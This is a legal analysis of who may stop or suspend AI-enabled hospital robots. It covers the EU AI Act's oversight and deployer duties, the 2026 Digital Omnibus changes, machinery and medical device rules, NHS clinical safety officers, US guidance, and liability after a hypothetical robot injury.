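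Some medical devices, such as lift robots, are also machines. The Medical Device Regulation requires these devices to meet the machinery requirements too, wherever a relevant hazard exists and those requirements are more specific than its own. A robot's medical purpose therefore does not in itself exempt its maker from the machinery rules on stopping.

### The AI Act's stop clause

The main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, apply to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. The Act calls the system's developer the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a hospital that leases a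 robot is normally still the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under paragraph 4(e), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to step in while the system is running, or halt it with a stop button or a "similar procedure" that leaves it "in a safe state".

The reference to a safe state helps hospitals, because a button that cuts the power to a loaded lift robot would not obviously meet that requirement. But the article doesn't define a safe state. For a pump that maintains blood pressure, the maker could reasonably argue that the right "similar procedure" is to switch off the AI and keep the pump running at a fixed rate.

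The clause applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a maker can argue about what a particular machine needs. It also covers only the people assigned to oversee the machine. A maker could therefore comply by providing a control that only those people can use, leaving a nurse from the next ward with no way to stop the machine. The article allows a stop button that everyone can use but does not require one.

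Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop the system, understand what it can and cannot do, detect anomalies, decide not to use it, and stay aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual may formally satisfy the last requirement, but the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions would probably have needed more than a warning.

### Competent overseers and suspension of use

The AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a steward. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an online copy of the amended law, shows that the 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged.

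The article doesn't define "authority", but a hospital would have trouble showing that an overseer had it if she needed a manager's permission to stop the machine. It would also have trouble showing that she had "support" if she had to cover more robots than she could reach. But the hospital, as deployer, remains free to organise its own staff, so the Act doesn't require the overseer to be in the room or even in the building.

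If a hospital has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the article also requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. It must do this "without undue delay". If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

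The article requires a hospital to suspend "that system", but it is unclear whether this means the single device or every identical one. If one of five identical lift robots misjudges a patient's weight, the other four probably run the same software, so the hospital should suspend all five until the maker has explained the error.

Three smaller duties would help after an accident. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work.

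### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

None of these duties yet applies to hospital robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted in July 2026, postponed them. It also treats medical devices differently from machinery, based on Annex I of the AI Act, which lists product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A. For products under Section B, most of the Act's requirements must be introduced through the product law instead.

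| | Medical devices | Machinery, including delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | A | B, moved from A by the Omnibus |
| Maker's duties, including the stop clause | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital's duties under Article 26 | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Do not apply, and the Commission does not have to add them |

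The last row matters most for stop authority. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 26. The maker of a delivery robot with high-risk AI will therefore have to let an overseer stop it, but the AI Act will not require the hospital to appoint a competent overseer or give that person any authority.

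The case for this is that the Machinery Regulation applies mainly to makers, so duties on hospitals would fit it badly, and employers already have duties under workplace law. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risk, notes that legislators wanted to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

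Not every delivery robot will contain high-risk AI. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, and its explanatory text excludes AI that serves only automation, convenience or efficiency. A model that plans the quickest route might therefore not count as a safety component, though one that detects people in front of the robot should. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a maker can't exempt a collision detector just by calling it a convenience.

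The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that covers a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory, and the answer could determine whether the robot's AI is classed as high-risk.

### Older models and a pending reform

Many robots will stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules even after August 2028. The Omnibus confirms that the rules do not apply to a type and model already lawfully on the market before that date, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit went on sale. If a maker sells its first surgical robot of a new model in July 2028, the rules will not cover an identical one that a hospital buys in 2031. The hospital's own duties under Article 26 would not apply either, because the exemption covers all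 operators and the Act counts deployers as operators.

*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported in April that critics thought the provision gave companies a reason to rush products to market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called it a loophole. The criticism is weaker for medical robots than for products such as hiring software, because the Medical Device Regulation applies to medical robots regardless of their age. But the criticism is strong on oversight, because that regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers with authority.

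The exemption has two limits. AI systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this may include robots in some public hospitals, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority. A robot with a learned model that is updated frequently may also lose the exemption if an update significantly changes its design. A hospital should ask the vendor whether each update does so.

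Medical devices could still follow machinery into Section B. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the final Omnibus rejected that move, but the Commission's proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation would make it. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* dates the proposal to 16 December 2025. TÜV-Verband's September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, warns that requirements such as human oversight would then no longer apply directly, and that it is unclear how far the Commission would restore them. The association represents product-testing companies, but its description of the legal effect matches what has just happened to machinery.

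The European Parliament's public health committee supports removing the overlap and leaving AI rules for medical devices to the Commission. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. If those rules survive the negotiations, hospitals could keep a duty resembling Article 26. Otherwise, they would lose the only duty that EU law on AI is currently due to place on them.

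### The clinical safety officer in England

Two NHS standards in England require a clinical safety officer, a role that European and American law lack. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. The officer must be a registered clinician with suitable experience and training in risk management. NHS England treats both standards as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

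In a hospital, the officer oversees the hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what the hospital has done about it. She also reviews the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough to use. She can delay a system before it reaches patients by refusing to approve its safety case. The standards do not make her responsible for stopping a machine at the bedside, and one officer may cover a whole hospital.

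The role also exists for health IT, meaning products that provide information for care. It would cover software that sends prescriptions to an infusion pump, but probably not a robot that only carries linen. Still, it shows that a health system can require each hospital to name a qualified person and give that person a specific task. A hospital could ask its clinical safety officer to approve a robot's stop and restart rules, and let the stewards on each shift apply them.

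### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

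None of the guidance is binding, and a hospital can't lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. The accreditation standards do have force, because a hospital can use its Joint Commission accreditation to show that it meets Medicare's conditions for payment. Those conditions require hospitals to keep their equipment at an acceptable level of safety and quality, whether or not it contains AI. If the Joint Commission moved parts of the guidance into its accreditation standards, hospitals would have a strong financial reason to comply.

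The elements suit software that gives advice better than they suit machines that move. Monitoring and training would help with a lift robot, and confidential near-miss reports could fill part of the gap that Part 803 leaves. But no element covers who may stop or restart a machine.

### One injury under both systems

Suppose that in late 2028 a delivery robot carrying blood samples turns into a doorway and knocks down a nurse, who breaks her hip and spends a week in hospital. The robot is a new model, so by that date the EU rules already adopted apply to it. The duty to report would be different if the robot had knocked down a visitor or patient instead.

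| Person injured | Hospital's duty in the United States | Hospital's duty in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Report to OSHA within 24 hours of learning that she has been admitted | Report a workplace accident under national law |
| Patient | No FDA report; some states require reports of serious injuries to patients | Depends on national patient safety rules |
| Visitor | Usually no federal report | No general EU duty |

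In the EU, the maker may also have to report. If the robot's AI is high-risk, the requirements the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation should include reporting serious incidents, whoever was hurt. US federal law places no such duty on makers of delivery robots. In Britain, the accident reporting rules known as RIDDOR require a report when a work-related accident on hospital premises breaks a visitor's hip.

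In both systems, the hospital has the first authority to suspend use, because it controls the corridor. It can take the robot out of service that afternoon and should do the same with others of that model. The vendor can usually disable the robots remotely too. In the United States, OSHA would need a court order to force a halt, and the FDA has no role. In Europe, the market surveillance authority can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall the product, and labour inspectors in many countries can prohibit the use of dangerous equipment. The AI Act's duty to suspend would not apply, because the robot is machinery.

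Liability depends on who was hurt and what went wrong. An American nurse injured by a robot normally receives workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault but bars most lawsuits against her employer. She can still sue the maker if the robot was defective, or the vendor if its remote supervisor was careless. A visitor can also sue the hospital, for example if it sent the robot through a crowded corridor against the maker's instructions.

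How a medical robot reached the market can affect whether an injured patient can sue its maker. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, not only the surgeon. Hospitals have good reason to keep such warnings and pass them on to staff.

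The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault and expressly includes software. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. That could help an injured nurse who has to explain why a robot's learned model failed to detect her. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable as a manufacturer, including a hospital that rewires a robot to work with the hospital's doors.

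National law still governs the hospital's liability for careless use and the legal position of a steward who failed to press the stop button in time. Employers are usually liable for their staff's ordinary negligence, but a job description that makes the steward "responsible for safe operation" could still give other parties a reason to blame her. A record of how many robots she was covering, and whether she could have reached the robot involved, would help her defence.

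### Does the law say who may press the button?

AI law rarely requires a stop function. Perez surveyed forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. In his account, American state laws on AI require reports, assessments or disclosure but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a system. A common complaint is that even where the law requires a stop function, it rarely says who may use it.

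Perez surveyed AI governance, however, and older laws on machines and workplaces also apply to hospital robots. They make the picture less uniform.

| Law | Does it require a stop function? | Does it say who may stop? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, as appropriate and proportionate | The overseers whom the deployer assigns |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, unless a stop would not reduce the risk | A remote supervisor, for some autonomous mobile machines |
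| FDA device rules | No general requirement | No |
| US general duty clause | Not expressly | No |
| US radiation safety rule, 10 CFR 35.24 | No, it concerns the officer's powers | The radiation safety officer |
| EU workplace safety directive of 1989 | No, it concerns employers and workers | Workers, in serious and imminent danger |

The complaint is therefore fair for the Machinery Regulation, which describes the button in detail but includes little about the people near it. It is partly fair for the AI Act, which names a category of people but leaves the choice to the hospital. It does not apply to American law on delivery robots, because no federal rule clearly requires the button.

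The EU's 1989 workplace directive, 89/391/EEC, is the main exception, and discussions of AI oversight tend to overlook it. It requires employers to ensure that workers can take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or other people, using their knowledge and the technical means available. Workers must not suffer any disadvantage for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. "Other people" would include a patient in a lift robot, so a European nurse has protection that the American rule for energy contractors would not give her.

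The directive still does not give workers full authority to stop a device. It applies only where the worker cannot contact her immediate superior, so a nurse whose supervisor is across the room might wonder whether she has to ask first. The exception for carelessness could also worry someone who has only a second to decide. A hospital can remove both doubts by granting that full authority in its own policy.

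The law gives the least guidance on when a stopped device may be restarted. None of the instruments in Perez's survey fully covers this, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires a hospital to suspend a risky system but sets no conditions for using it again. A hospital that has taken a robot out of service after an injury will usually have no rule on who must agree to the robot's return to the ward, unless the hospital has written one.
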